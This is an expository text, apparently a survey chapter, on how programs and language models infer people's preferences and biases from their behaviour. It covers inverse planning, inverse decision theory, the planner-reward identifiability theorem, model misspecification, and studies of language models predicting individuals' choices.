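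From Alice's path, the program infers that she is either a Naive planner or very prone to random errors. If she is a Naive planner, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, but not too much more (between 10.5 and 18 with the numbers above). If it were worth 9, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth 20, she would have walked past the donut shop on the way.

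If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's path is that she wanted noodles, went to the shop without knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. The program can't estimate how much she likes noodles without also estimating what she believed. Her path suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she thought the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, the path is equally likely whether she loves noodles or hates them.

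For a record like the diner's, this program produced the probability of 0.59 for the café mentioned earlier, while the simple calculation gives 0.27. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the program also used the routes. On the way to the café, the person took Beth's detour, which makes little sense for someone who would rather have had a donut. A model that doesn't account for temptation treats this detour as a random error, which makes its predictions of later choices vague.

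Evans and colleagues wrote the person's decision process as a short program in WebPPL, a programming language that can work backwards from a program's output to the likely inputs. Researchers can therefore add another bias by changing a few lines. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) describes a more general framework in which limits on a person's rationality constrain their behaviour alongside the workings of their environment. (Language models can also guess at people's preferences, without anyone writing down a choice model.)

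However, the program can only find explanations that its designers included. Suppose Beth took the long way because her former husband works at the donut shop. No combination of utilities for food, beliefs about opening hours and impatience describes this, so the program would spread its probability over the explanations it has. It would probably infer that she was avoiding temptation, and it might assign that explanation a high probability.

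### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested their program by comparing it with people, assuming that people are good at guessing one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In the first of three experiments, 120 participants saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They had first seen two meals that suggested the diner preferred the café, which made it less plausible that the diner simply liked donuts more. They also knew that the diner had accurate information. Participants rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Those who saw Alice's path rated giving in to temptation highest, and those who saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest. Other explanations, such as wanting variety or liking a long walk, scored lower.

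In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier meals and wrote their own explanations. There were 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. The program and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring categories, but this is a modest success because the only category left was "other". Both also favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. As an example of a false belief, one participant suggested that the diner did not know there was a closer donut shop. The program gave temptation a lower score because temptation explains these paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as 10.5 to 18 for Alice.

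In the third experiment, 50 people saw the record of three meals, and 27 of them (54%) inferred that the diner preferred the café. The researchers compared this share with the program's probability of 0.59. They reported a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people that is about one standard error, and the 95% margin is about 14 points. The result is therefore compatible with an even split. The share of people who chose the café also doesn't measure how likely they thought it was to be the favourite. If all 50 had thought it was 59% likely, all 50 might have chosen it.

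A more basic limit is that there was no real diner whose preferences anyone could check, and the experiments tested whether the program agrees with other people's guesses. Evans and colleagues recognised this and named finding a better standard as a priority for further work. People's guesses would be an especially poor standard for a grave decision in a complex, unfamiliar situation.

The psychologists who developed inverse planning had good reason to test their models against human judgments, because they wanted to explain how people understand each other. Baker and colleagues found that their models predicted people's guesses about the goals of the figures in the mazes. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a more detailed test and also found support for the idea that people infer preferences by reasoning backwards from a model of decision-making. But as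 Bergen and colleagues explain, such models describe observers who assume that people are rational, whether or not people really are. A program that perfectly reproduced this assumption would also reproduce people's mistakes about each other.

### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

With softmax choice, a program infers the strength of a preference from how often someone makes mistakes. If people never made mistakes, their choices between guaranteed outcomes would reveal only how they rank them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives an example of a machine learning a person's utility for options numbered from 1 to 9. Its prior is a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves instead of a short list of candidates. The machine can learn the curve only up to a non-decreasing transformation, so it can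 tell which options are higher but not by how much. As with the two patients considering the same operation, a ranking is not enough to advise someone on a gamble.

Decisions people make when they cannot be sure which option is right can supply the missing information. **Inverse decision theory** uses these decisions to infer how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another. A 2005 thesis by Kalatu Davies and a 2006 paper by Richard Swartz, Davies and three co-authors introduced it to study doctors who choose treatments after a few tests. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell worked out when it can succeed and how many decisions it needs.

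One of their examples is an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers who may have a dangerous disease. Let *q* be the probability that a traveller is infected, *c* the cost of quarantining a healthy person, and 1 − *c* the cost of letting an infected one go. (Only the ratio between the two costs matters, so they can add up to 1.) Quarantine is a mistake if the traveller is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*c*. Release is a mistake if the traveller is infected, so its expected cost is *q*(1 − *c*). Quarantine is the better choice when

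*q*(1 − *c*) > (1 − *q*)*c*,

which simplifies to *q* > *c*. The point at which the official starts to quarantine people is therefore equal to *c*.

Suppose she quarantines travellers once their chance of infection passes 5%. Then *c* is 0.05 and 1 − *c* is 0.95, so she treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless quarantine. Counting travellers gives the same ratio. Of twenty travellers who each have a 5% chance of infection, on average one is infected and nineteen are healthy. If she is indifferent between quarantining all twenty and releasing them all, one missed case must be as bad to her as nineteen needless quarantines.

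Uncertainty helps because people make the same obvious decisions whatever they value. Suppose a second official quarantines people only above a 30% chance of infection, which means he treats a missed case as a little over twice as bad as a needless quarantine. If every traveller had taken a perfect test, both officials would quarantine all the infected and release all the healthy, so a program could not tell the officials apart however many decisions it had. It could tell them apart if a traveller had some symptoms and a 10% chance of infection, because the first official would quarantine him and the second would let him go.

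Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions a program needs to observe to find a person's threshold depends on how many fall close to it. Suppose that travellers' chances of infection are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that the program must find the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. By their formula, about 370 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the program may need about 3,700. Even then, if the true threshold is 5%, the estimate could be anywhere from 4% to 6%. An estimate of 4% would imply that a missed case is 24 times as bad as a needless quarantine, while 6% would imply that it is about 16 times as bad.

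A border official or an emergency doctor may make thousands of such decisions, but a patient makes only a few about her own life. Even one gamble puts a bound on how she values an outcome. If she understands the odds and accepts the operation that cures eight people in ten, she must value life with chronic pain below 0.8. Narrowing the range further would take gambles with different odds, which she may never face.

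### When the decider makes mistakes

Inverse decision theory can also allow for some systematic mistakes. In Laidlaw and Russell's main example, a doctor in a busy emergency room decides whom to treat for a heart attack, and may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose she sends home a patient whose risk is 40% based on his heart tracing, but only 3% based on his blood pressure and heart rate alone. If the program assumes that she studied the tracing, it will infer that she considers a missed heart attack at most one and a half times as bad as needless treatment. If it correctly assumes that she ignored the tracing, it can infer only that her risk threshold for treatment is above 3%, so she may consider a missed heart attack up to 32 times as bad.

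The program may not know which information she ignored. Laidlaw and Russell show that it can sometimes infer this along with her threshold, but it needs to observe many more decisions and make further assumptions about how her possible ways of deciding differ. They don't claim this works for every kind of mistake, and they cite a proof that a program cannot in general separate a person's preferences from their irrationality using behaviour alone.

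A program could also estimate a separate threshold for each group of patients. If the doctor treats insured patients whose risk is above 5% and uninsured patients whose risk is above 10%, she acts as if a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as needless treatment for an insured patient but only 9 times as bad for an uninsured one. She might be appalled to learn this. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to detect such unfairness, and warn that AI systems trained on human decisions could reproduce it.

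Their method assumes that the program has the true probabilities, and that the person minimises expected cost using whatever information she considers. They acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely known in practice and that people may not weigh risks in this way. Suppose alarming news leads the border official to think every low-risk traveller is five times as likely to be infected as he really is. She still wants to quarantine people whose risk is above 5%, so she stops everyone whose true risk is above 1%. A program that uses the true risks will infer that she considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a needless quarantine, when the correct figure is 19. Someone could find the mistake by asking her how likely she thinks each traveller is to be infected, but not from her decisions alone, because she would make the same ones if she judged the risks correctly and did consider a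 missed case 99 times as bad.

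## Can behaviour alone show what someone values?

Every method described so far assumes something about how people turn values into choices, such as perfect rationality, softmax choice or a tendency to give in to temptation. If enough data could replace these assumptions, a program could learn from behaviour alone both what a person values and what mistakes they make.

### One behaviour, many reward functions

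Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits more than one reward function. If a reward function gives every outcome the same number, whatever the person does is optimal. Less trivially, suppose a cyclist gets a reward of 10 for arriving home. A second reward function also gives 10 for arriving home, but adds 5 whenever he rides onto a certain bridge and subtracts 5 whenever he rides off it. Every ride home still adds up to 10, so the same routes are optimal under both functions, although the second seems to describe someone who likes bridges.

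This change is an example of potential shaping. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), and replaces the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s*′ with

*R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now (1 for the cyclist). Another kind of change spreads a reward differently over chance outcomes. If an action leads to the toss of a fair coin, it doesn't matter to a rational agent whether heads is worth 10 and tails nothing, or both are worth 5. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order exactly when these two kinds of change, together with multiplication by a positive number, turn one into the other.

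This ambiguity is manageable if the program knows how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if a program correctly assumes softmax choice and has unlimited data, it will learn a reward function that ranks all ways of behaving as the person's own does.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), asked what happens when the program does not know how the person chooses. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation.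 A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose a man takes his heart tablets every morning. The obvious explanation is that he wants to live and acts sensibly on that wish. But he may want to die and always do the opposite of what would serve his aims. Or he may want nothing at all and take the tablets mechanically.

All three explanations fit everything he does. If the sensible explanation is the pair (*p*, *R*), the perverse one is (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its opposite. The two minus signs cancel:

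(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The mechanical man's planner produces the same behaviour, π, whatever reward function it receives, so it can be paired with any reward function, even one that is zero everywhere, and still explain what he does. Mindermann and Armstrong add another explanation, in which the reward is 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for anything else. This would mean that he never makes mistakes, and that he wanted to drop a tablet down the sink if he did so.

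More data can't help, because the proof already assumes that the program has the man's entire policy. The explanations all predict the same actions in every situation, including ones he will never meet. They give his actions the same probability, so a Bayesian update on those actions leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the program starts with odds of a thousand to one in favour of the sensible explanation over the perverse one, it will have the same odds after observing him every morning for ten years.

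This problem is worse than that of the woman whose choices had never put her speech at risk. The program could have learned something about her preferences from a single choice between her speech and a few extra months of life. Mindermann and Armstrong note that observing people in enough different environments can remove that kind of ambiguity if they choose optimally. It cannot do so when their degree of rationality is unknown.

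A system cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Suppose one of two treatments is worth 1 to a patient and the other −1, and the system cannot tell which is which. If it picks one, the patient may end up 2 units worse off than with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, the patient loses 1 unit on average, half the worst possible loss. According to a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that Mindermann and Armstrong apply, no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst case for every possible reward function.

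### Why simplicity does not help

A natural way to choose among explanations that fit someone's behaviour is to pick the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, or *K*.

Take any pair of planner and reward function that fits the man's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function produces his policy. A program that writes out the pair therefore needs only a line or two more to write out the policy. In the other direction, a program that writes out the policy needs only another line or two to produce the mechanical planner, whose one instruction is to follow that policy. So

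*K*(mechanical explanation) ≤ *K*(policy) + a little ≤ *K*(any pair that fits) + a little more.

The mechanical explanation is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. By the same argument, so is the explanation in which the man wants whatever he does. The perverse explanation differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so it is about equally complex.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these extra lines are short. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the right explanation, but only if they already knew it.

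Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the mechanical one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy only has to specify what people would pay, but a sensible explanation also has to specify how much of each price is due to the irrelevant number. If this argument is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations, and even if it is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish what the man wants from its exact opposite.

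### Was Kasparov trying to lose?

To choose between such explanations, a program needs a **normative assumption**, an assumption about which behaviour expresses a person's values and which is error. The theorem shows that the program cannot infer this assumption from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They add that people must share some normative assumptions, because they routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree.

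Stuart Russell questioned whether the result matters in practice. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose, but he had himself tried to lose at chess to his young daughter. He wanted to encourage her without making it obvious, and sometimes he won because she missed the opportunity he had left her. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell this game from one that a mediocre player was trying to win. We judge Kasparov differently because he was playing in public for $700,000. But that judgement depends on the normative assumption that people care about dollars in a way they don't care about Monopoly money.

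Russell's objection shows that some normative assumptions are easy to grant. Anyone who accepts that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want can dismiss the perverse Kasparov and the perverse man with the tablets. But this assumption is less useful when both explanations are plausible. The woman with the chronic illness may avoid hospital because she values her time at home, or because of a phobia that she would like to overcome. In either case she is mostly getting what she wants. People also don't always share normative assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

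Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because they are trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. He tested this on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. When he described Kasparov making a weak queen move against Deep Blue, GPT-3's answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, its answer was that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

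This test was very easy because the description of the second game included Kasparov's wish to encourage his daughter, so GPT-3 hardly had to infer his motive. Later models can handle far subtler cases, but they also get their assumptions from text. A model can learn from text that people who play for large prizes want to win. But people often disagree in that text about whether a patient who refuses treatment is being brave, frightened or sensible, and a model that adopts the most common view may be wrong about a particular patient. One critic of the proposal pointed out that people's written accounts of each other's goals are rare and often incomplete. He suggested asking a language model how someone with a given goal would behave, then working backwards from behaviour to goals, as in inverse planning.

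Armstrong warned that a model may write sensibly about human flourishing even if its concept of flourishing differs from people's. He also noted that nobody has defined flourishing for every future situation. His proposal is a reasonable way to obtain normative assumptions, and it gets around the theorem by adding information that behaviour does not contain. Someone still has to check whether those assumptions suit the person who needs help.

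### Predicting well and getting the values wrong

A program can also go wrong when its assumptions are sensible. **Misspecification** is a mismatch between how a program assumes people choose and how they really choose. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Owain Evans described its dangers in their article *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017).

Some mistakes concern what the person knows, as with Beth and the closed noodle shop. If someone takes a drug widely known not to work, they may believe that it does, or have picked up the wrong bottle, or want its side effects. A person who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. Other mistakes concern what the person could do. If a program wrongly treats an option as available, it may infer that the person was keen to avoid it.

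Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last possible day. One program assumed that she chose optimally apart from random errors. After she had relaxed for six days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper. When she finally did the work, the program attributed all her behaviour to random error, and its estimate of her preferences became almost as uncertain as at the start. Another program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the model of temptation described earlier, and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

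Checking how well a program predicts behaviour can miss such errors. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A program that understands the goal, but misjudges the person's schedule on two of the days, will be right only 98% of the time. Anyone who chose the more accurate program would pick the one that is wrong about what the person values. The mistake would show when a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first program would expect the person to carry on with the boring tasks.

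Testing the programs in more situations would expose that error, but not every error about values. The smoker described in the 2015 paper at least wishes to quit, and he could tell a program so. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment certain to work. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would start again. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, yet we would not expect a helpful system to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from such situations.

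Someone could reply that Bob just likes smoking, and that a system shouldn't look for a deeper preference. Observing Bob can't settle this, because he would behave the same way in either case. Steinhardt and Evans think that people decide such cases from their experience of addiction. They also mention relying on choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, since these tend to reflect their values better. This is another normative assumption, but many people would accept it for decisions about their own treatment. It is hard to turn into a workable program, and patients in an emergency have no time for a trial period.

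### How much does a small error matter?

No choice model is perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong values or completely wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that either can happen. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and the true choice model can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible. Their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the program happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

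Their second result limits the average error. If the choice models satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, and *c* depends on how strongly the condition holds. Halving *D* then halves the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes even more rewarding. That sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

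They tested the second result on simulated agents with various biases and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its choice model more like the players' real behaviour, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a disastrous one in the reward.

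This is encouraging, but the reward function in the game was a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew it. Calculating *D* requires knowing how the person would choose given their true values, which in real life would mean already knowing those values.

The guarantee is also much weaker for people who plan far ahead. Hong and colleagues give a limit on *D* for a program that misjudges how much someone cares about the future. The limit is fairly tight if each step into the future halves a reward's weight for the person (a factor of 0.5) and the program assumes a factor of 0.49. If the true factor is 0.99 and the program assumes 0.98, the limit is more than a thousand times looser. The actual error may be far below the limit, but the guarantee is least useful for decisions whose consequences last for years.

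Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, and object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions, which is by the difference in the values they assign. If one function assigns an outcome 0.001 and another assigns it −0.001, this measure treats them as very close, yet maximising them leads to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is 0 when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 when they rank them in reverse order. They work out exactly which departures from a choice model keep the error below a given threshold, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

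The disagreement arises partly because one side describes what can happen and the other what usually happens. Designers of a robot that learns to land a spacecraft can rely on the usual case, because they will notice if it crashes. Someone advising a patient about a single operation has more reason to worry about the exceptions, and nobody knows how many of people's actual biases are exceptions.

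In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that identifying the right bias may matter more than measuring it exactly. Programs that assumed softmax choice did very badly when the person was short-sighted. Programs that allowed for short-sightedness did much better, often even when they assumed the wrong degree of it, but someone still has to know which bias to include.

A program might instead learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 using demonstrations from several similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. The planner-reward theorem explains this difficulty, since a perverse planner with reversed rewards can fit every task as well as the sensible one. Mindermann and Armstrong mention two assumptions that can make such learning possible. Researchers can start from a planner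 that is nearly rational, or train the program on examples whose reward function they already know. With people, the second option requires decisions for which we already know what the person wanted.

### A test with known targets

People's true values are unknown, so it is hard to check whether a method has found them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (October 2026) instead studied three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and told them what to value. Each model received one of 23 instructions with a definite target, such as to care only about its own earnings, or equally about money and the environment. It then played three games with a partner who followed a fixed rule. In one game the players contributed to a common fund, in another they tried to prevent a shared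 loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out.

Apart from a fixed scale, the researchers' utility function was

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*,

where *X* and *Y* are the earnings of the language model and its partner, and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* are for money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. A negative *q* means that the model seeks inequality. The share *a* is how much of the weight on money goes to the partner's earnings. The choice model also allowed for several kinds of error, such as random lapses, a habit of repeating the last move, and looking only one step ahead. The researchers estimated the preferences and the errors together.

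The estimates broadly followed the targets, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game. They were most accurate when the instructions were extreme:

| Quantity | Target | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on equality (*q*) | −1 | −0.99 |
| | −0.5 | −0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.98 |
| Weight on money (*m*) | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| | 1 | 0.98 |
| Partner's share (*a*) | 0 | 0.05 |
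| | 1 | 0.93 |

A language model told to value only money was easy to recognise, but the average estimates for a weight of a third and a weight of a half were almost the same. These averages combine instructions that differed in other ways, so some individual pairs may be easier to tell apart. The estimates also depended on the game. When models were told to value only the environment, the average estimate of *e* was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, but 0.42 in the game about the shared resource.

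It isn't clear how much of this was due to the method. The targets were instructions, which a language model may not follow exactly. The method predicted new choices better when its estimated preferences could depart from the targets than when the researchers fixed them at the targets and fitted only the errors. This suggests that the language models did behave somewhat differently from their instructions. But an error that the choice model leaves out could also distort the estimated preferences, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together does not uniquely separate them.

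The study also relied on normative assumptions. Its choice model never allows an agent to favour the options it values least, which rules out the perverse explanation. It also treats near-optimal behaviour as more likely unless the choices are evidence against it. These assumptions are reasonable for games with clear rules and a known partner. The researchers could also collect up to 1,400 plays of each game for every combination of language model and instruction. A patient choosing between her voice and a better chance of survival provides far fewer decisions to learn from, and her choice may well depend on the difference between a third and a half.

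## How well do language models predict a person's choices?

A large language model can predict a person's choices without an explicit utility function or choice model. Researchers put what they know about the person into the prompt, such as a list of past choices, an interview transcript or a short conversation. They then describe a new choice and ask what the person would do. The model uses what it learned from its training text about how different people talk and behave to infer what the prompt leaves out.

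In a case like Beth's, a language model could guess from one sentence about her former husband's job why she avoided the donut shop, which the inverse planning program could not do. But nobody can inspect a language model to find its assumptions about temptation or error, whereas the designers of the inverse planning program wrote those assumptions down.

General knowledge can also lead a language model to make similar predictions for everyone. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues report that language models often infer generic preferences and miss what is particular to the individual. Such a model can still score well, because what most people would choose is usually a good guess for any one person. We can therefore learn little from its score until we know how well it would do without any information about the person.

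### What does information about the person add?

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) made this comparison using gambles. The 267 subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Each subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and was able to look back at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices twice, once from the old choices and once from the written instructions.

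The model matched 74% of a subject's new choices when given their past choices, and 71% when given their written instructions. A baseline with no information about the subject matched 65%. Out of 13 questions, these rates equal about 9.6, 9.2 and 8.5 correct answers, so past choices added little more than one correct answer over the baseline. With just two past choices, the model did as well as with the written instructions.

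An expected-utility model fitted to the same past choices matched 75%. It describes each subject with only two numbers, one for how much they dislike risk and one for how consistently they choose. So for simple gambles, the language model's broad knowledge of people gave it no advantage over a short formula. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, past choices again led to more accurate predictions than instructions did, but by a smaller margin.

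*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) summarises a better-known result, in which agents based on interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This score is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, not the share of predictions that were right. For example, if someone repeats 80% of her original answers and the agent matches 68% of those original answers, the agent's score is 68/80, or 85%.

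The study behind this figure is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. In a revision from late 2026, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 various kinds of information about each person and compared its predictions with that person's answers to 150 questions:

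| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Every method scores well in the right-hand column. Even a program that gives everyone the same answer, and so uses no information about the individual, scores 75% on this measure. Using that program as the baseline is more informative. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points higher than this baseline, and the interview closes half of the gap. The interview and survey together close two-thirds of it, which is a substantial improvement.

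A program can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, more or less at random. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. A program could therefore score 100% on the adjusted scale and still have more to learn.

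Newer models may have improved predictions slightly. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an earlier version of the study gave adjusted scores of 83% for the interview alone and 86% for the interview and survey together. The scores with Claude Opus 5.5 are four to six points higher, though the two versions may not be comparable.

High accuracy can also hide a failure to tell people apart. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents based on long surveys matched 71.7% of people's answers, which is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But *Who are you?* (2026) cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which agents based on more than 500 answers per person correlated only weakly with that person's responses, at 0.20 across 164 outcomes. The studies asked about different things, which may explain part of the contrast,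 and they also used different measures. If 90 patients in 100 would accept an operation, a program that predicts acceptance for everyone is 90% accurate, but it can't identify the ten who would refuse, and a patient who wants help with her own decision needs to know whether she is one of them.

### Why do people's own instructions do worse?

Ellis and Huang's subjects could see their choices while they wrote their instructions, so it is surprising that the instructions predicted less. In an earlier version of the study, from April 2026 with 147 subjects, the instructions predicted the choices they could see no better than new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 matched only 69% of the choices they could see.

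The researchers then had Claude write a description of each subject's preferences from the same 13 choices. Predictions based on these descriptions matched 74% of the new choices, nearly as many as predictions based on the choices themselves. GPT-5.4 wrote less useful descriptions, though it predicted well from Claude's. Most of the information in the choices could therefore be put into words, but the subjects had trouble doing this themselves. Subjects whose choices departed from expected utility theory in well-known ways had the most trouble. About a quarter of the subjects showed no such departures, and their instructions were as useful for prediction as their choices.

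Other kinds of preference may be harder to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B models to predict verdicts such as which papers win prizes and which stories readers vote for. They compared models that used only written criteria with models that could also learn directly from the texts. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in law and journalism, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. The study covered the tastes of whole communities and did not try to measure how well one person can describe their own.

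People are also poor judges of which source to use. Ellis and Huang asked their subjects which of the two agents should make the new choices for them, and 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. In the April version, subjects who trusted their own instructions expected them to match 7 percentage points more of their choices than the record would, but they matched 4 points fewer.

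In that version, Claude matched 72% of the new choices when it had both the instructions and the past choices, compared with 75% when it had only the past choices. The two sources led to different predictions for a quarter of the questions. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions two times out of three, although the past choices were the better guide. GPT-5.4 followed the past choices nearly half the time and did about as well with both sources as with the past choices alone.

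Whether Claude was wrong to favour the instructions depends on what the agent is for. Ellis and Huang point out that prioritising explicit statements may be desirable for safety. If a patient has written that she refuses a feeding tube, few people would want a system to overrule her because her earlier choices suggest otherwise. The match rate can't show whether Claude was wrong, because it measures how well an agent predicts choices, and an accurate prediction may not reflect what someone values.

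### Correcting a program's guesses

People may find it easier to correct a description of their preferences than to write one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people. Each person judged 20 moral dilemmas by choosing which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. The language model Qwen3-32B first proposed ten considerations that might matter in such dilemmas, including privacy, tradition and social harmony. A separate statistical model then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each consideration. This method combines a language model's general knowledge with an explicit utility function.

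Using the ten considerations made predictions on new dilemmas 8.1 percentage points more accurate than using ten arbitrary combinations of features of the text. The researchers then let participants give feedback. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice suggested they cared about, and could keep or remove each one. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points. Others could adjust how strongly each statement applied to them, which raised it by 2.3 points. Both groups preferred the summaries of their values that used their feedback, and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate. Feedback helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which is often the case for high-stakes decisions.

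In a parallel experiment with 449 people choosing films, using participants' feedback on which statements to keep or remove did not improve predictions (the estimate was 0.7 points lower). Participants still preferred the summaries that used this feedback, and their preference was more than twice as strong as in the moral dilemmas. People can therefore approve of an account of their values that is no better at predicting what they choose. This weakens one safeguard for a system that only informs, because a widow who reads that she has always put her family before money may accept the description just because it sounds like her.

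### Short histories

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that a program was slow to learn a person's preferences in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI systems. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, two past choices worked as well as a written prompt. For PRISM, 1,396 people in 35 countries rated competing answers from 21 language models in late 2023. The median participant had six conversations.

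The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to twelve features of an answer, such as its length and its relevance to the question. To check these estimates, they randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and made separate estimates from each. If the estimates had captured lasting preferences, the people who seemed to care most about length in one half should also have seemed to care most about it in the other. The average correlation between the two halves was 0.021, which is close to zero.

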